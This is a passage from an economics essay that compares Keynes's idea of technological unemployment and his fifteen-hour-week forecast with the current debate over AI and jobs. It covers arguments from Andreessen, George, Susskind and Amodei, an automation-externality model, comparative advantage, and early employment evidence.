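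Many economists doubted that wants would ever run out. Küsters and Schneider cite Gregory's 1930 article in the *Economic Journal* as an early example of the argument that ever-increasing wants would create new employment. Samuelson wrote in the first edition of his textbook that "an infinite number of tunes are still to be written". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks useful work could run out, but a poor one to Keynes, who expected people to write tunes, or do whatever else they enjoyed, without needing to be paid. Samuelson also allowed that people could turn to leisure and recreation if they ever had enough goods. He thought they were unlikely to have enough, so he disagreed with Keynes about what people want, not about whether the amount of work is fixed.

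Keynes had partly conceded Gregory's point by admitting that relative needs might be insatiable. He never said how much of people's spending went on them, and without that his forecast has little support. His two kinds of need also leave out a good deal. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, gives the example of the telephone, which was a luxury until most people had one and then became a necessity. People's need for a phone to keep in touch depends on what others have, even though they are not buying it to feel superior.

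### What happened to working hours

Keynes's prediction that working hours would fall held for the first forty years. According to Friedman, full-time American workers averaged 69 hours a week in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. Then the decline stopped. The average was 39.2 hours in 2007 and 38.5 in 2012, although output per head was still on course to reach about eight times its 1929 level by 2029.

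Friedman blames growing inequality. The real income of the median American family grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year over the next four decades. Most families therefore never received the gains that were supposed to make them content with less work. The timing fits well, but median income still rose a little after 1973 and hours did not fall at all, so Friedman also has to appeal to habit, comparison with others and products such as the telephone.

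Freeman, Becker and Rayo have an explanation that applies to well-paid people too. A higher wage lets people earn the same income in less time (the income effect), but it also means each hour off costs them more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Becker and Rayo think Keynes went wrong by watching English gentlemen, who lived on land and investments and so gave up no wages by being idle. Their behaviour was a bad guide to what a highly paid surgeon or lawyer would do.

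Keynes's prediction looks more accurate for Britain if retirement is included. Crafts found that annual working hours fell by almost a third between 1931 and 2011, but were still far above the 780 hours a year that the prediction implied. He also estimated how many waking hours a 20-year-old man could expect to spend outside paid work during the rest of his life, and found that the total rose by 60 per cent, from about 173,000 to 277,000. Crafts calculated that Keynes might have predicted a lifetime increase of only 51 per cent, based on 1930s expectations about life expectancy and retirement at 65.

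This does little to confirm the satiation argument. On Crafts's figures, about 72,000 of the 104,000 extra hours come from living longer, and only 32,000 from doing less paid work. Two-thirds of the increase falls in retirement. If an hour of retirement is valued at half as much as an hour earlier in life, the total gain is smaller than in Crafts's version of Keynes's prediction.

Friedman also criticizes Keynes for assuming that everyone would share in the reduction of work, which is a more serious objection than the charge that he assumed a fixed amount of work. The economist James Meade imagined in 1965 that automated industries would need only a small part of the population, that wages would fall, and that the rest would have to serve the owners of the machines as butlers and kitchen maids. Friedman finds this outcome more likely. However, he confuses Keynes's two claims when he describes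 the fifteen-hour week as the form Keynes expected technological unemployment to take.

### People who want shorter hours

Walker points out that economists who accuse advocates of shorter hours of the fallacy tend not to name anyone. Jennifer Hunt attributed the idea of a fixed amount of work to "a wide-spread popular belief" about shorter hours, and Lawrence Katz wrote of "many individuals". *What's Wrong with the Case AGAINST Shorter Working Time?* (2011) adds that people can divide work differently whether the total is growing, shrinking or staying the same. Whether they would benefit from doing so is an empirical question.

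Lionel Robbins, an opponent of government interference, also saw that hours affect jobs. Angry Bear's *The Poverty of Fallasophy* quotes him writing in 1929 that recommending longer hours when demand is not elastic was "either very ignorant or very Machiavellian". In a trade with such demand, as in the shoemaker example with an elasticity of 0.5, more output per worker means fewer jobs.

Walker's own case for shorter hours rests on a theory that Sydney Chapman published in 1909. Chapman argued that tired workers produce less per hour, and that competition pushes the working day beyond its most productive length, because an employer who lets his workers rest may lose them to a rival who pays slightly more. Using estimates from 1962, Walker calculates that cutting the full-time week from 42 hours to 37.8 would raise output per hour by 4.9 per cent. Employers would then need 5.9 per cent more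 full-time workers to produce the same output, rather than the 11 per cent they would need if output per hour stayed the same.

That calculation holds output constant, as Katz accused advocates of shorter hours of doing. Walker can answer that he expects lower unit costs to increase sales and create further jobs. But he admits that the productivity gains would take time, while employers would have to pay the fixed costs of extra staff at once.

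## How the two sides of the AI jobs debate use Keynes

Both sides of the debate about AI and jobs cite Keynes's essay, but usually different parts of it. People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment cite his prediction of a fifteen-hour week, which never came true, while those who fear it cite his definition of technological unemployment. But some of the best-known participants make arguments that resemble his, or his critics', without relying on him.

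### The sceptics

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was accusing people of the lump-of-labour fallacy years before chatbots became popular. In a *Financial Times* column that the blogger Sandwichman quotes in *Supply Creates Its Own Demon*, he called the fear that robots will take every job "textbook Luddism". He gave fuller reasons in 2023, when he expected AI to set off much the same compensation effects that Say had described in 1803, with new industries employing displaced workers (Fortune, 2023). In March 2026, he called the idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect" and said that programmers who use AI end up with more work (Fortune, 2026).

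This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that each task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people, but it leaves open how long the new industries will take to appear. Atkinson (2025), who works at a Washington think tank, argues from history instead. He cites a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers that new technology put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk, and replies that people have adapted to such disruptions before.

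David George, a colleague of Andreessen's at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, does mention Keynes. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, George (2026) calls the panic about AI the old lump-of-labour fallacy "with updated branding". He says Keynes was wrong to predict a fifteen-hour week because people found new things to do with the labour that machines freed. But Keynes based that prediction on the satiation argument, so its failure shows that people wanted more than he expected, not how quickly displaced workers find jobs.

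George also argues that an AI job apocalypse is possible only if human wants suddenly stop growing. This overlooks the possibility that they keep growing and AI does most of the work of meeting them. He accepts that there will be "painful transitions" and supports retraining. He rejects the claim that AI will cause permanent unemployment across the whole economy, but Keynes did not make that claim about the machines of 1930.

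George's most useful example is travel agents, which he takes from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, yet the share of the population in work is about the same after allowing for ageing. Average weekly pay at the agencies rose from 87 per cent of the overall average to 99 per cent. George concludes that the former agents found work elsewhere, but these figures cannot show that, because other people may have taken the new jobs, as partly happened after telephone exchanges switched to dial. Pay may also have risen partly because the worst-paid agents left first.

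### Susskind and the question Keynes left open

In *Work, Out of Reach*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) starts from Keynes's definition of technological unemployment. He credits Keynes with coining the term, though Keynes probably did not, and complains that Keynes hardly explained it. Keynes mentioned the "revolutionary technical changes" of his time but did not say why people might fail to find new uses for labour. The complaint is mostly fair, though Keynes did blame high interest rates for some of the trouble.

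Susskind divides technological unemployment into two kinds: structural, when there are not enough jobs, and frictional, when there are enough jobs but people cannot take them up. He gives three causes of frictional unemployment. Workers may lack the skills that the jobs require, live in the wrong place, or stay out of work because the jobs on offer do not fit their idea of who they are. A former steelworker, for instance, might refuse to become a care assistant. Susskind thinks this "identity mismatch" is perhaps the most significant of the three, although it has had the least attention.

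He expects frictional unemployment to matter most for now and in the medium run. He argues that the distinction means little to people out of work. It matters a great deal to governments, because training and help with moving house can reduce frictional unemployment but cannot supply jobs that do not exist. Frictional unemployment also cannot involve the lump-of-labour fallacy, since by definition the jobs exist.

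Susskind misreads Keynes on one point. He asks why we might not find new uses for labour in the future, "as Keynes worried", but Keynes was worried about his own time and expected the problem to pass. Küsters and Schneider found the same mistake in economics journals. George makes roughly the reverse mistake, because he treats a forecast about leisure as a forecast about jobs.

### What Amodei argues

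One of the most prominent warnings came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent. Some critics replied that he had committed the lump-of-labour fallacy, and he answered them in an essay in January 2026.

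In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts the economists' account of the past. He describes how machines first made farmers better at parts of their job and then took over whole parts. If machines do 90 per cent of a job, each worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent and so produce ten times as much. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories. Amodei concludes that there is no fixed "lump of labor".

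Amodei then gives four reasons why AI is likely to be different, one of which is speed. In about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all of some engineers' code, and people cannot change jobs that quickly. He says that speed alone would not stop employment from eventually recovering, but would make the transition unusually painful. This argument about the speed of adjustment is very close to what Keynes wrote about 1930, though Amodei does not mention Keynes when he makes it.

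Amodei argues that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. Someone who lost a job in one of these fields could normally try another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at the new jobs that would otherwise have employed displaced workers, which is why he calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". He adds that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it could displace people of lower intellectual ability across many occupations, and retraining might not help them.

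Amodei's remaining reason is that AI companies look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them. Closing even small gaps matters because, in his farming example, a machine that does 90 per cent of a job makes the worker ten times as productive, and one that does 99 per cent a hundred times, but a machine that does all of it needs no worker. Even at 90 per cent, employment holds up only if customers buy the extra output. If the price falls to a tenth of its old level and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, they buy only 3.2 times as much, and a trade that employed 100 people needs 32.

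In May 2026, Amodei used the 90 per cent example again, on stage with Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase. He linked it to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents this as a change of story, but it was mainly a change of emphasis. The January essay contains the same example, and in May Amodei again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies.

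By June he sounded gloomier. In a footnote to his essay *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox. Business Today (2026) quotes him as writing that "significant enduring job loss" may be intrinsic to the technology. His company was less definite about the numbers. The framework it published with the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes separate recommendations for unemployment of roughly 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unprecedented level.

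George calls the prediction of permanent mass unemployment "unhelpful marketing". Anthropic does sell AI, but George's firm invests in technology companies, so both sides have a financial interest in the debate.

### Firms that lay off each other's customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain how slow adjustment could hurt firms as well as workers. They cite Keynes only as an early example of the fear of displacement, but they start from a scenario close to his definition of technological unemployment, in which AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. Displaced workers have less to spend, and a firm that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

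In their model, an industry has N identical firms, and each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. An automated task saves the firm s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of using AI. It costs the industry as a whole ℓ in lost sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. Because the firms divide the market equally, a firm that automates loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. A firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k.

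Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is 100, AI costs 30 per task, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and k is 100.

| Lost pay that workers recover (η) | Tasks each firm automates | Tasks automated at the highest combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 69.5% | 65% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

When workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, each firm automates almost twice as much as would be best for the firms together. Automation then adds 1.2 to profit for each original worker, whereas it would add 6.1 if all ten firms held back. A firm that held back alone would give up savings and still lose sales because of the other nine. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task could correct this excess. Retraining would narrow the gap, but a universal basic income would leave the incentive to automate unchanged.

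η is an assumption, so the model does not show that displaced workers will be slow to recover their income. The problem is small if they recover 90 per cent of it and disappears if they recover all of it. A sceptic could also object that each firm in the basic version has a fixed number of tasks. But displaced workers can find jobs elsewhere, and the paper reports that the gap grows when the model lets AI raise output.

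The paper's treatment of spending is more questionable. The basic version assumes that wages never fall and that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, although the paper reports that the gap remains when it relaxes these assumptions. The basic version also measures the damage only by wages and profits, which leaves out buyers who still have their incomes and now pay lower prices. In the shoemaker example, the money these buyers saved paid for the replacement jobs.

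### Comparative advantage

Economists answer the fear that AI will do the new jobs too by citing the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain by dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or handle 100 phone calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or handle one call. In the time the AI takes to handle a call, it could write ten reports, while a person could write only one in the time they take to handle a call. It therefore makes sense to leave calls to people as long as there is not enough AI to do everything.

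This guarantees people some work but not a good wage, because nobody will pay a person more for a call than it would cost to have AI handle it. If AI is so scarce that an hour of it costs $3,000, a person can earn up to $30 an hour. If an hour of AI costs $10, the person can earn at most 10 cents. Many goods would also be cheaper then, but food and housing prices might fall much less than wages.

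Amodei accepts the law of comparative advantage but doubts that it would help workers much if AI were thousands of times more productive than people. Wages might be very low, and even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could make hiring one pointless. The argument that comparative advantage will protect wages therefore depends on AI remaining scarce relative to everything people want it to do.

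### Where the disagreement lies

None of these warnings depends on the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) traces the disagreement to how fast AI improves and spreads, and to how strong and how fast job creation is. Job creation raises the questions of how fast displaced workers can move into new jobs and whether AI will do those jobs instead.

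How fast jobs disappear depends on what AI can do and how quickly employers adopt it. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's on 83 per cent of 220 tasks. The best system tested by that month reached professional quality on only about 4 per cent of freelance projects that take a person several days. Stronger models have come out since, but employers may take years to reorganise their work around them.

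Forecasts like Amodei's depend just as much on how fast workers move into new jobs. If unemployed people take six months on average to find one, machines would have to displace about 22 per cent of all jobs every year to keep unemployment at 10 per cent. If they take two years, displacing 5.6 per cent a year is enough.

Keynes's definition covers both of these speeds, but it does not cover an AI that also does the new work, because he assumed that people would do it. If AI did most of the new work, displaced people might never find jobs even as the total amount of work grew. The outcome would resemble what people who believe the amount of work is fixed expect, but the cause would be different.

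### What the employment figures show so far

The evidence of harm is strongest for young people. In a November 2025 preprint that Tawil cites, Stanford researchers found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment had not changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 among older workers or in occupations not exposed to AI. The finding is relevant to how quickly jobs disappear, and suggests that the first effects fall on people at the start of their careers.

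AI may not be the only cause of young people's trouble finding work. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points out that hiring of teenagers for seasonal jobs also slowed, even in sectors that AI has hardly touched. A general slowdown could account for part of the trouble, though it cannot easily explain why young people's employment fell in jobs exposed to AI in particular.

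Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that AI had no material effect on American unemployment, which stood at 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen among the more exposed workers relative to the others. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

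McCrory's result is evidence about how fast jobs disappear and, less directly, about how fast displaced workers find new ones, since unemployment can stay low if they do so quickly. It is compatible with the Stanford finding. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer or analyst. A graduate who settles for a job in a café does not count as unemployed at all. McCrory notes that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened.

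Lichtenberg thinks these findings are hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for labour. They count against the early end of the forecast, since unemployment was still far below 10 per cent a year after the Axios interview. But the forecast runs to 2030, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

The employment figures give almost no evidence of whether AI will also do the new work. McCrory's most relevant evidence is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any job on the US Labor Department's list of occupations, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. That list covers only existing jobs. McCrory concedes that standard economic models allow for a far more drastic outcome if AI begins to automate innovation.
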